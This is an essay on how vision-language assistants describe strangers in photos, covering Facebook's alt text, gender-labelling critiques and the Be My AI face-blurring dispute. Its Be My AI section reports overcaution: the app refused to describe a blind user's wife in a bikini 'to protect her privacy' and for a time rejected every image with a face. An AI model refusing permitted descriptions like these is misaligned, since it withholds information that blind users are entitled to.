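# How vision-language systems should describe strangers they cannot identify

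## What describing a stranger involves

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and users show them pictures of other people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report on GPT-4's vision feature, describes a sample of early testers' traffic from July and August 2023. A fifth of the prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, and "who is this?" was among the typical questions.

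Often the person in a picture is a stranger to the user, and the assistant should not name them. To describe the person, it still has to decide which words for appearance are appropriate, whether to mention race, gender, disability, religion, health or mood, and whether an innocent description could help somebody work out who the stranger is. Much of the disagreement over these questions comes from confusing different acts and different people's interests, so it helps to begin with what the assistant does.

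### From photograph to sentence

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language system, which has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and processes the patches the same way it processes text.

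Anthropic's *Vision* gives Claude's patch size as 28 by 28 pixels, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ patches. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels uses 36 × 36, or 1,296. Larger images are scaled down first. A photograph 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to 2,576 pixels wide on Anthropic's newer models and to 1,456 on the others. A name badge 60 pixels across in the original would then be about 40 or 23 pixels across, and the smaller figure is less than one patch. Whether a model can read a stranger's name may therefore depend on a resolution limit the user doesn't know about.

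The answer comes out one token at a time. A token is a word or a chunk of one: Microsoft's *Transparency note* gives the example of "hamburger", which splits into "ham", "bur" and "ger". Write Z for the converted patches, q for the question and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. At each step the model computes

P(aₜ | Z, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

the probability of every possible next token given the picture, the question and the answer so far. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step.

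This procedure does not separate observation from guesswork. The model produces "beard", "man" and "grieving" in the same way, and each word may depend more on patterns in language than on the image. Researchers have to allow for this when they test such models. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each test with a control run in which the model gets the question without the picture, and counts only the difference between the two results as the image's contribution.

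### Where a rule can enter

A developer can intervene at several points to shape how the model describes strangers, and these interventions differ a good deal in what they can achieve.

Training data are the earliest influence on how a model describes a stranger. Developers typically train the projector on pictures paired with text, then train the projector and language model together on visual questions and answers, as *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Both stages train the model to give high probability to the words in the examples. If the people who wrote those words mentioned skin colour only for dark-skinned people, the model learns to do the same. The data also determine whom a model can name. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive,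 Sam Altman, whose picture appeared many times in its training material, but could not recognise people with few pictures online. Filtering the data can weaken this ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a filtering step intended to reduce personal information in the data, but not its effect on captioned faces.

The next stage is training on preferred answers, in which developers use human judgements of good and bad replies to adjust the model. For GPT-4's vision feature, OpenAI added examples of questions it wanted the model to refuse. One paired a photograph of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?", and the desired reply was a short apology. In OpenAI's own tests, the finished model refused every request of this sort and more than 98% of requests to identify someone. The company called the approach conservative and the model's refusals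 about people "fairly broad but imperfect". That seems fair, because a model that has learned to decline questions about people will decline some harmless ones.

Standing instructions are easier to change. Developers call them the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. In July 2024 Anthropic used the system prompt to tell Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind". The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the passage, noted that it applied only to Anthropic's own apps and not to the API, through which other companies build on the model, and wondered whether Claude might be more capable with faces there (Willison, 2024). The prompt for a later model, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has no line about faces, but it mentions an "image_reminder", one of several notes that Anthropic may send the model when an automatic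 classifier is triggered. The missing line proves little, because parts of the prompt remain unpublished, as Willison has pointed out, and Anthropic still states that Claude refuses to name people in images.

Filters work outside the model. Microsoft blurs every face it detects before a picture reaches the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. De Angeli (2025), in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*, reported that these models commented on posture when asked about a facial expression, while the same models reached through OpenAI described the expression. Users can't easily talk the system out of blurring a face, but blurring hides expressions as well as identity, and it doesn't always hide identity. Feyisetan (2023), in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service*, acknowledged that a model could still recognise a popular athlete from a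 team jersey and its number. Other filters check text in the picture. OpenAI ran uploaded pictures through text-recognition software to catch forbidden requests written inside them, and a developer could use the same step to catch a name on a badge.

### Three people on a platform

The following photograph is invented. Each of the positions examined later will have to describe it.

A blind traveller on a railway platform takes a picture with a phone and asks the assistant who is nearby. Three people appear in the picture.

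- Person A has dark brown skin and short grey hair, uses a powered wheelchair and wears a hospital lanyard with a readable name.
- Person B has light skin, a beard, a skirt and wet eyes.
- Person C is a child in a headscarf and a school uniform with a crest.

The traveller has asked only "Who is nearby?" and might want names, a head count, or someone to ask about the next train.

### Five things an answer might do

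*Naming* means saying who a person in an image is. An assistant can do this without using the person's face, for example by reading the name on their lanyard and reporting that this is who they are, although people tend to associate naming with face recognition.

*Matching* means judging whether two pictures show the same person. Suppose the traveller sends a photograph from the previous evening and asks whether the bearded person was there too. A "yes" would reveal that the same stranger has turned up twice, even without a name. Dedicated face-recognition systems compare face templates, which are strings of numbers computed from faces. A vision-language model can attempt the comparison without templates because it can process several pictures together. OpenAI's 2023 rules require the same refusal for matching as for naming.

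Calling person B "a man" applies an *identity label*, a word that puts a person in a social group, such as "Asian" or "disabled". Saying that person B has a beard and wears a skirt reports *visible features*, which anyone with sight could find in the image. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) examines how a social network and two museums describe people to blind audiences. It quotes Sina Bahram, an adviser to the museums, who makes the same distinction and says that a description should include skin colour, because it can be seen, but not ethnicity, because it has to be inferred.

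Even a description limited to visible features can lead a listener to guess traits the speaker left out, because a visible feature can serve as a proxy for them. Hanley and colleagues imagine a description consisting only of "person" and "red nail polish". With so little else to go on, a listener may rely on the nail polish as a sign of gender far more heavily than someone looking at the whole picture would.

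The remaining act is *ungrounded inference*, a conclusion about a person that neither the image nor the user's text supports. OpenAI's examples are answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" Saying that person B on the platform is grieving would also qualify, because the picture shows wet eyes, which wind or hay fever could also cause.

People mix these acts freely in ordinary speech. Calling person A "a disabled doctor" combines a label ("disabled") with a guess ("doctor"), since hospitals also give lanyards to porters, volunteers and visitors. Sorting the acts does not settle which of them do harm, because a plain report of something visible may disclose a *sensitive trait* as surely as a label does. A sensitive trait is a fact about a person, such as their ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, that can hurt them if it is disclosed or misstated.

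### Who stands to gain or lose

The user in this case is blind and wants what a sighted passenger gets from a glance. The practical gain can be large. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a promotional account of an app for blind people, describes one user who found a way through a railway system with the app's step-by-step directions. But a blind user usually cannot check the answer against the scene. Hanley and colleagues report that Facebook's researchers worried about this when they built automatic alt text (written image descriptions that screen-reading software speaks aloud), since a wrong tag could lead a blind person to make an embarrassing remark. Sighted users can see the beard for themselves, so they are more likely to want a name or a guess from an assistant.

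A, B and C are bystanders, people who appear in an image without having asked to be photographed or described. They may gain something, perhaps a politer approach from the traveller, but they have more to lose. A demeaning or mistaken description does representational harm, which is caused by how a person or group is portrayed rather than by denying them a good or service. A detailed and accurate description may permit re-identification, which is working out who an unnamed person is from a description, an image or clues in the scene. Bystanders rarely hear what the assistant said about them, so they cannot correct it.

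The person who took or posted the picture also has interests. Facebook considered letting people review the automatic descriptions of their own photographs. Hanley and colleagues write that the company worried this would create work for the owners and leave blind users feeling socially indebted, and that a machine's caption might intrude on the owner's creative control.

The developer wants customers, and the chief executive of Be My Eyes spoke of "an enormous commercial opportunity". It also wants to avoid lawsuits. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff told De Angeli that the face blur was partly due to privacy regulation and that customers could not switch it off. Unlike the other parties, a developer decides in advance, setting one policy for a great many pictures it will never see.

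### A posted photograph and a live camera

These interests depend on the setting. Someone who posts a photograph has chosen to publish it, often knows the people in it, and could supply names or preferred words. The description may stay attached to the photograph for years, and many people can read it, including the person described. Hanley and colleagues note that a gender label written by the platform, unlike a listener's private guess, may reach the person it describes and stigmatise them.

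The traveller on the platform is both the user and the photographer. No one has chosen to publish the picture, and the people in it have not agreed to appear. The answer has to come within seconds, before the people move, but only the traveller hears it and can sometimes clear up a doubtful point by speaking to the stranger. Protections designed for recorded or broadcast images don't suit this situation well. According to Google Cloud's *Person blur guide*, Google sells a tool that masks faces or whole bodies in video at five frames a second. Placed between the traveller's camera and the assistant, it would shield all three bystanders but remove most of what the traveller had asked about.

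### The choices the picture forces

Hanley and colleagues separate three doubts about any word in a description: whether the software has applied it correctly, whether the category is sound and visible, and whether the detail matters in this picture. Their example of a wheelchair raises little doubt on the first two points, because a model can detect one reliably and there is little dispute about what it is. But mentioning the wheelchair is essential in some pictures and draws needless attention to a disability in others, so confidence that a word is accurate is not enough reason to include it.

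The platform raises that problem several times over, and others besides:

- Should the answer include person A's wheelchair, and if so as an object in the scene or as a fact about the person?
- If it gives A's skin tone, must it give B's as well? Mentioning a trait for some people and leaving it unsaid for others, who then pass as the normal case, is known as marking.
- May the assistant read out the name on the lanyard, which any sighted passer-by could read? May it mention the hospital?
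- Is person B a man, a woman or a person, and does "a beard and a skirt" avoid that question or merely hand it to the listener?
- Are B's eyes wet, is B crying, or is B upset?
- Does the headscarf belong in the description of a child, given that many listeners will hear a religion in it?
- The crest may identify C's school. Does C's age change what the assistant should say about it?
- Should the assistant volunteer any of this, or give a bare count and wait for the traveller to ask?

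## The case for leaving identity out

The simplest way to handle the disputed words in the description of the platform picture is to leave them out. On this view, an assistant should call a stranger "a person" and omit race, gender and similar labels unless someone in a position to know has supplied them. Defenders argue that software makes mistakes about people, that nobody can read these categories from a person's looks, and that a wrong or unwanted label harms the person described. Better software would weaken only the first of these arguments.

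Facebook put much of this view into practice in 2016, when it launched automatic alt text for the photographs on its platform.

### How Facebook chose its words

Unlike a vision-language model, which composes free-form sentences, Facebook's system checked each photograph for a fixed list of concepts and strung together the ones it found. Facebook therefore decided how to describe people by choosing which words to put on the list.

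Hanley and colleagues reconstruct Facebook's procedure from the company's public statements. Thirty annotators reviewed 200,000 randomly selected photographs and picked three to ten prominent concepts for each. Facebook kept the 200 most frequent concepts as candidates, then removed 103 because people might dispute their definition, they were hard to define visually, or an algorithm would struggle to learn them. The removed concepts included "woman", "man", "girl", "boy", "young", "happy" and "landmark". The remaining 97 included "baby", "child", "smiling", "beard" and "jewelry".

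Facebook dropped the gender words, despite interest in them, because it considered gender "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph can show. It was less strict about age. Hanley and colleagues suggest that people agree more readily about who is a baby than about who is young, which would explain why Facebook kept "baby" and dropped "young".

Facebook required about 80% confidence before the system used an ordinary concept on the list, and as high as 98% for a few sensitive ones. Race was apparently one of the sensitive ones, since a company representative told the press that the system would need much more confidence before suggesting it. Facebook therefore excluded gender on principle but allowed the system to suggest race if its confidence was high enough. That is hard to defend, because race is no easier to define or see than gender.

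According to Facebook's *Under the hood*, the engineers' account of the launch, the finished description followed a set order. It began with the number of people, which the software estimated by counting faces, and whether they were smiling, then listed objects and finally the setting, as in "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor."

Tests with blind users supported the caution. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, concluded from their interviews at Facebook that wrong information is often worse than missing information. They gave the hypothetical example of a system that mistakes a small woman for a child, leading a blind user to mention the child to a friend who has none. Facebook had also tried attaching a confidence level to each concept, but participants found this ominous or robotic and trusted the system less. The company chose to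 omit anything doubtful and to use "may contain" to acknowledge the remaining risk of error.

### How Meta's alt text treats people now

Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) announced that the list had grown to more than 1,200 concepts, which the software had learned from billions of public Instagram images and their hashtags. Descriptions now opened with "May be", and the company still left out any concept the software could not recognise reliably. Facebook had tested the concepts for accuracy across gender, skin tone and age, which does not mean that descriptions would mention those traits. Hanley and colleagues note that Facebook did not say whether its rules on sensitive words had changed.

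Facebook's automatic alt text could name people in photographs if they had agreed to face recognition. Facebook withdrew this feature in November 2021. The alt text would still indicate that a person was in the photograph but would no longer include the person's name.

Later examples suggest that automatic descriptions continued to omit gender and race. Accessible Social's *The Problem With Meta's Auto-Generated Image Descriptions* (2023) compares ten of Facebook's descriptions with ones written by Alexa Heinrich, a social media strategist. None of Facebook's ten mentions gender or race. Where Heinrich described a stylish young woman in a silk scarf and a felt hat, Facebook had "1 person and hat". Another picture, which Heinrich described as showing two young women in bikinis, became "2 people, child, people swimming, ocean and beach". If Heinrich was right about their ages, the software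 mistook a young woman for a child, which is almost exactly the mistake that Schiller and Farivar warned about.

The feature remains in use. The American Foundation for the Blind lists it in its guide to Facebook, and Accessible Social still judged the results "usually" not very good in a guide last updated in July 2025. Meta's newer effort for blind users is a Ray-Ban glasses assistant that people can set to give detailed responses (Williams, 2025, *How We’re Advancing Accessibility at Meta*).

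### What 98% means at this scale

A threshold of 98% sounds safe, and for one person describing a few pictures it would be. Somebody who described ten photographs a day with that accuracy would make a mistake about every five days. Hanley and colleagues put Facebook's uploads at 350 million images a day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten carried a sensitive tag and that each tag was 98% likely to be right. The number of wrong tags a day would be

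350,000,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.98) = 700,000.

At the ordinary threshold of 80%, there would be 7 million errors. Many of the photographs would never reach a blind listener, so fewer people would hear errors than that. Even so, a platform operating at this scale may reasonably refuse to make a guess that would be harmless from a friend.

The sum also assumes that 98% is the share of tags that are correct. A confidence score is just a number that a model produces, and it matches the model's accuracy only if the model is *calibrated*. This means that, for every score s,

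P(tag is correct | score = s) = s.

When a calibrated model gives tags a score of 0.98, 98% of them are correct. An overconfident model might get only 90% right, which would raise the daily errors from 700,000 to 3.5 million with the same scores.

Public accounts of Facebook's threshold blur this distinction. Hanley and colleagues quote press reports that describe it in terms of the system's confidence, whereas Facebook gave its engineers' standard as a "minimum precision of 0.8". Precision is the share of a concept's tags that are correct when checked. It is a better guarantee than confidence because it comes from counting results, but it is still an average over the photographs checked. If 20 tags in 1,000 are wrong, precision is 98%, but if all 20 mistakes fall on the same group of 40 people, the tag is wrong half the time for that group.

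Facebook's method is hard to apply directly to a vision-language model, because the probability the model gives each next word reflects both doubt about the person and choice of phrasing. "Woman" might get a probability of only 0.5 because "person" and "lady" fit the sentence as well, even if nothing in the picture made the model's guess about gender uncertain. A developer who wants the assistant to use identity labels only when its confidence is high therefore needs another way to measure confidence. A rule against using these labels at all is easier to write and check, which is a practical argument for leaving identity out.

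### The argument against automatic gender recognition

In February 2020 Google stopped labeling people "man" or "woman" in Cloud Vision, a service that labels images for other companies' software, and switched to "person". Google told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited its own principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias (*Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*). Frederike Kaltheuner, an expert on AI bias, welcomed the change because sorting people into male and female "assumes that gender is binary" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *Google AI tool to no longer label people in photos*, 2020).

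Taken literally, Google's sentence is too strong, because people often infer gender from appearance and are usually right. A better claim is that appearance is evidence of a person's gender, but far less reliable evidence for some groups than for others. Scheuerman and colleagues tested this in *How Computers See Gender* (2019), a study of commercial face-analysis and image-labelling services. They collected more than 2,000 Instagram pictures through hashtags such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary, and judged the services' answers against the hashtag, not an onlooker's impression. The software misclassified trans men about 30% of the time and non-binary people every time, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*.

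Better training might reduce the errors about trans men, but a classifier that can only answer "male" or "female" is wrong by design about every non-binary person. The 30% is a poor guide to current models, since the services date from 2019 and people who post under such hashtags aren't a random sample. The sampling problem doesn't affect the finding about non-binary people, because the classifier has no correct answer for any of them.

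Os Keyes and Foad Hamidi, whose work Hanley and colleagues summarise together with Scheuerman's, are among the scholars who object to automatic gender recognition, meaning any software that assigns a gender to someone from a picture. They argue that it treats gender as a fixed choice between two options and misidentifies people who don't fit. Part of their objection is to classifying people at all, which greater accuracy would not address. Hanley and colleagues point out that this objection applies to human describers too, since a museum cataloguer can also give someone a gender they never chose.

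A vision-language model can avoid part of this criticism because nothing in its design forces it to choose between two labels. It can write "a person" or "someone in a skirt". But when it writes "a man" about a stranger, it assigns a gender, as the older classifiers did, usually with no sign that this is a guess.

Accuracy is also hard to measure. If annotators label pictures of strangers as "man" or "woman", a model that agrees with them 98% of the time has learned how strangers look to annotators. The 98% doesn't measure how often the model is right about the people themselves.

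### Microsoft's withdrawal and its exception

Microsoft went further than Google in June 2022. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that its face-analysis service would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. The company said it dropped emotion because the term has no agreed definition and because it is hard to generalise from facial expressions to feelings across regions and groups. It also feared that customers could build the predictions into products that stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

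Some of the attributes Microsoft withdrew are surprising. A beard is plainly visible, and Facebook had chosen "beard" and "smiling" for its list because they seemed safe. Microsoft's worry about misuse helps explain the difference. A company that sells attributes to other businesses cannot see how its customers will use them, whereas Facebook wrote the whole description itself and knew it was for people who use screen readers.

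Microsoft, which withdrew the most labels, also made an exception for users like the traveller on the platform. It would keep these capabilities for "controlled accessibility scenarios" and build them into applications such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. The withdrawal is good evidence that selling predictions about strangers to any customer is risky, but the exception supports making those predictions available to blind users.

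The rest of the industry did not agree either. Hanley and colleagues report that in April 2021 Amazon's Rekognition still predicted from faces whether people were male or female, and Microsoft's own captioning service appeared to mention gender in some cases but not in others.

### How a label injures

Mistakes about people are worse than most other mistakes. Hanley and colleagues contrast wrongly tagging a sensitive characteristic with mistaking an apple for a pear. Facebook's researchers feared giving a blind user an error like the one Google's image tagger made when it labelled Black people as gorillas. One such tag demeans a whole group of people, so counting it as one error among millions badly understates the harm.

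Everyday errors do harm mainly when the listener acts on them. If the assistant calls person B "a man" and the traveller says "Excuse me, sir", B may have to correct a stranger in public or let the mistake pass.

An accurate label can be unwelcome too. A trans person may have told only a few friends that they are trans, and someone who uses a wheelchair may not want it to be the first thing strangers hear about them. Confidence thresholds don't prevent this, because the label is correct. Saying "person" avoids the problem without the assistant having to know who would mind.

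### Three kinds of uncertainty

All these concerns fall under the three doubts Hanley and colleagues raise about any descriptive word, and answering one doubt does not answer the others.

Facebook's thresholds deal with *technical accuracy*, the doubt that better models reduce.

*The nature of social categories* raises two problems. First, there may be no stable category to detect. The meanings of race, gender and disability shift over time and between places, and "young" has no agreed boundary anywhere. Second, even if a category were stable, a camera might not be able to detect it. Many disabilities are invisible, and race involves much more than visible features. Facebook struck out the gender words in response to both problems, neither of which more training data would have solved.

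*Salience in context* depends on both the picture and the listener's relationship to the people in it. In interviews that Hanley and colleagues draw on, some blind users said it was useful to know the identities of people they dealt with on social media because it helped them adjust how they spoke. Facebook asked its annotators what was prominent, but it used their answers to build a single list for all photographs on the platform, which cannot account for differences between listeners or pictures.

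The case for leaving identity out is strongest when it rests on the nature of social categories, because an assistant has good reason not to report a trait as seen if nobody can see it. The case is weakest on salience, because a blanket rule of silence treats identity as unimportant in every picture, which is wrong whenever identity is what the picture is about. In a photograph of a lunch-counter sit-in from the American civil rights movement, "four people at a counter" is accurate but leaves out the reason anyone took the picture.

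### "Ten people, car"

The artist and researcher Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through Facebook's system for *Image May Contain*, a 2017 exhibition about this kind of loss. The system described a picture of President Kennedy riding through Dallas moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car." Hanley and colleagues report that Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, said such descriptions were "stripped of valence" and called the tool "famously useless in the blind community".

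Sighted users discovered the problem in July 2019, when an outage left Facebook showing descriptions in place of pictures. Global News' *Here’s why Facebook says user photos have ‘automatic’ descriptions* records one that read "Image may contain: 1 person, beard". Complaints have continued, and the American Foundation for the Blind (2025) warned that automated captions may reinforce the inequities they are meant to address.

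Defenders can reply that leaving identity out did not cause the failures in these examples. "Ten people, car" is uninformative because the system could list objects but not explain an event. Adding everyone's race and gender would not have told a listener that the man in the car was the president or that he was about to be shot. Hanley and colleagues likewise distinguish the system's technical limits from its policy on identity. Those limits have since eased, and a vision-language model can now describe actions, positions and clothing in full sentences while still calling everyone "a person".

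Perkins Access' *Why you shouldn’t rely on AI for your alt text* offers a good test of this reply. Facebook described one image as "4 people, people standing and outdoors". The human description says that a man walking with a woman turns to look at another woman, his lips pursed as if whistling, while his companion looks at him with wide eyes and an open frown. If "person" replaced "man" and "woman", most of the scene would survive, including the turned head and the frown, but readers would lose the familiar situation of a man ogling a woman in the street, which is much of the joke. The defenders are right that most of the detail missing from Facebook's description had nothing to do with gender, but some of it did.

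They can also point to evidence that a sparse description is better than none. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes a two-week trial in which Facebook randomly assigned 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, to have the feature or go without. In the survey of about 550 blind and visually impaired people that Schiller and Farivar report, 73% of those without the feature found it extremely hard to tell what recent photographs were about, against 42% of those with it. The system produced this gain without ever mentioning gender. But the trial compared it with no description at all, so it cannot show what users lose when details are left out, and 26% of respondents asked for more detail about the people in the pictures.

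When Facebook consulted screen-reader users again for the 2021 version, they said accuracy mattered most. This supports leaving out guesses. It gives less support to leaving out details the software gets right. To justify those omissions, defenders have to rely on the interests of the people in the picture.

### The platform under this position

Asked who is nearby, an assistant that follows this position might answer:

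> "There are three people near you on the platform, two adults and a child."

It could add how far away each of them is. It would leave out skin tone and the headscarf, because they are proxies for race and religion. It would not read out the name on the lanyard or mention the hospital or the school crest. It would not report B's wet eyes, because a listener would take them as a sign of B's mood. It would keep "child", as Facebook's list did, although that is also a judgement from appearance.

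Defenders of the rule might disagree about the beard, which Facebook reported and Microsoft stopped detecting for most customers. The wheelchair is an even harder case because if it stood in the traveller's path, the assistant would have to mention it as an obstacle, and so reveal something about person A that the rule was supposed to withhold.

The assistant would not mislabel any of the three people. The traveller would know there was someone to ask about the next train, but could not use the assistant's description to tell the two adults apart or to address either of them. A traveller who felt safer approaching a woman might ask whether either adult was one, and the assistant would have to reply that it could not tell from a photograph.

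## The case for telling blind users what a sighted person would see

A sighted traveller on the platform could see at a glance which adult had the beard. They would also see everybody's skin colour, hair and clothes, get a rough idea of their ages and probably form an impression of their gender, and nobody would object to their looking. Many blind people, and organisations that work with them, think an assistant should pass on the same information. They argue that leaving it out means blind people know less than everyone else about the people around them, purely because they are blind.

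Be My Eyes wrote in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that its users hoped for "the same helpful information a sighted person obtains from just looking around". OpenAI used almost the same comparison when it explained that blind testers wanted descriptions of faces because a sighted person gets this information by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror.

Giving blind users the information a sighted person would have doesn't entitle them to guesses about a stranger's diagnosis or sexual orientation, because sighted people can't see those either. Most onlookers also couldn't name a stranger from their face, and Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking for basic descriptions, not identification. Refusing to identify people is harder to justify when the user already knows them, because sighted people recognise their friends across a room. OpenAI wrote that it hoped someday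 to let blind people do this too, once it had dealt with the concerns about privacy and bias.

It is less clear what counts as seeing. Sighted people notice a beard and form an opinion about gender in the same moment, and that opinion is partly a guess. On a cautious version of the argument, the assistant should report only the beard. Sina Bahram's advice that museums give skin colour but not ethnicity fits this version. On a bolder version, the assistant should also report the first impression, since sighted people act on first impressions all the time. Blind people differ over which they want, and their answers depend a good deal on where the picture comes from.

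### What people want to know, and where

Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision adults in the United States, aged 18 to 67, for between 75 minutes and two hours each. They asked participants to open several websites or apps on their phones and talk through the images they came across. The interviews covered news, social networks, shopping, employers' sites, dating, productivity software such as Word, and electronic publications. The title comes from a woman's complaint about Facebook's automatic descriptions, which left her wondering whether "person, shoes, and trees" meant a naked person standing on top of a tree.

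The researchers listed every detail that at least one participant considered important for a given kind of source. The counts below therefore show how many kinds of source each detail was listed for, not how many participants wanted it.

| Detail about a person | Kinds of source where somebody wanted it (of seven) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 5 |
| Race or diversity | 5 |
| Name | 4 |
| Facial expression | 4 |
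| Clothing and grooming | 3 |
| Body shape or size | 2 |
| Hair colour, hair style, eye colour, tattoos | 1 each |

Participants' reasons for wanting these details explain the pattern better than the counts do. For news pictures, participants wanted to know why an editor had chosen the image, and one wanted race included because it helped her hold news organisations to account for racial profiling. On social networks, they asked about expressions because a smile and a smirk call for different replies. A man looking at an employer's site wanted to know whether the board members were "a bunch of white guys", and a woman said you probably wouldn't want to work somewhere if the staff all looked miserable.

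Participants listed the most physical details for dating sites, including body type, hair and, for some, eye colour and skin tone. None of the 28 had ever used a dating site, so they were predicting what they would want. Several doubted that anyone could describe attractiveness neutrally, and one said he did not want a third party telling him someone was handsome.

One participant said she would rather be "on sensory overload" than miss something, while another had no time to hear that a bird was flying over the people in a news photo. These answers count against both Facebook's single list of permitted words and an assistant that recites everything it can detect.

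Race divided participants most sharply. Some thought a description should include it when the image accompanied a story about social justice or culture. Others argued that equality meant getting all the information a sighted person has, including race. Still others doubted that anyone could accurately tell race or ethnicity from a picture, and thought that perhaps only the person pictured could say. The same objection led Facebook to drop gender words, so some blind users share the concerns of cautious developers.

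Stangl and colleagues asked about pictures that somebody had chosen to publish, so their findings may not apply to bystanders on a railway platform. Their list of wanted details also omits disability and religion, perhaps only because nobody raised them.

Describing strangers is more urgent when they are physically nearby, because a blind person's safety may depend on it. In 2017, Stacy Branham and colleagues studied how visual information about others can help blind people manage their personal safety. Their paper's title begins with two questions, "Is Someone There? Do They Have a Gun". A head count answers the first, but the second requires describing what a stranger is holding, and the person asking can't reasonably wait for the stranger's permission.

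### Be My AI and the blurred faces

Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers, who looked through the phone's camera and described what they saw. In March 2023 it started working with OpenAI on Be My AI, a feature that sends the user's photograph to GPT-4 and returns a written description. The user can ask follow-up questions.

According to OpenAI, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the feature between March and early August. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about one and a half each. Be My Eyes had about 500,000 blind and low-vision users at the time, all of whom might eventually use the feature.

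Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in Wellington, New Zealand, was one of the early testers of the new tool. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* repeats a comparison he gave The New York Times. A social media picture carried the description "woman with blond hair looking happy". When Mosen put the same picture through the tool, he learned much more, including that she was wearing a dark blue shirt.

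Then the app stopped telling him about people's faces, as he explained in the Times report, which Deccan Herald ran as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. IAPP's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT image analysis feature* (2023) dates the report to July. OpenAI had begun blurring faces before the model processed the picture. The company worried that the model might recognize famous faces and, according to The Decoder, that it might assign a stranger the wrong gender or emotional state. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the company wanted a two-way conversation with the public and would accept it if people wanted none of this.

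Blind users wanted descriptions of people and objected when an app provided them inconsistently. On AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind people who use Apple products, a man described asking for more detail about a photograph of his wife in a bikini. The app replied that it was respectful and wanted to protect her privacy. His wife, who had posed for the picture on a beach and was listening beside him, burst out laughing. Another user reported on 18 September that the app had refused to describe faces about two weeks earlier, had described them a few days later and was now refusing again.

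David Redmond, writing for the Irish sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, says he and two colleagues found that by then the app rejected any image containing a face, where previously it had only blurred faces. Some people who lost the feature had used it to hear descriptions of their own children for the first time. Arguments in Facebook groups reached "boiling point", and many users blamed Be My Eyes.

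On 18 September Be My Eyes published a statement siding with the users. The company acknowledged "legitimate privacy considerations", but said the missing descriptions made it hard for blind people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs, and widened cultural gaps that they wanted to close. It also warned that it might not be able to restore full descriptions soon. But Redmond found them working again the next morning, shortly after the company updated its privacy policy. He asked the chief executive what had happened, and received a reply confirming that the feature was working and referring him to the statement.

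A week later, OpenAI said it was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe "features of faces and people" without naming anyone, because of the benefit to blind users. OpenAI's compromise was to apply the equality argument to a person's appearance but not to their identity.

The compromise has lasted. *Using Be My AI*, the Be My Eyes help page, says the feature can describe pictures containing faces but cannot identify the people or give detailed information about them. In Illinois, it does not describe faces at all. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act has led to litigation costing companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions comply with the act but does not want to risk the service for everyone else. A blind person in Chicago therefore gets less information than one in New York, for reasons unrelated to either person's needs.

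The episode shows how strongly users felt about descriptions of faces, but it reveals little about how those descriptions affected the people in the photographs, who took no part in the argument. Redmond noticed this at the time. He did not think the privacy concerns were unfounded, because the app had once called somebody's hair messy and had once given him a person's name without his asking. He compared the dispute with the rule that a taxi driver must accept a guide dog. Society has decided that the passenger's right comes first in that case, but he thought it had made no such decision about faces. The comparison favours blind users less than it might seem to, since a taxi driver has chosen to serve the public and a bystander has not.

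### Assistants in daily use

More recent research suggests that people now complain instead that assistants talk too much. Mirchandani (October 2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, reported on a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gives blind users lengthy answers rather than the specific information they need.

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind adults who tried five tasks in a laboratory, used the app in their own lives for ten days, and discussed the results in a final interview. The researchers collected 418 interactions, 363 of them during the ten days of everyday use. In those 363, the median user typed or dictated 10 words, and the median response was 160 words long. A response of that length takes about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking pace, although many people set their screen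 readers faster.

Much of the problem was that Be My AI described the whole picture before the user could ask anything. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room and already had a question in mind when she took the picture, but she first had to sit through information she did not want.

The app also described positions from a sighted viewer's point of view, such as "top left of the image", which doesn't help someone who can't see the image. Participants preferred directions relative to their body, their hand or a landmark they knew. When one woman told the app that she was blind and could not see the frame, it described more fully where things were in relation to each other.

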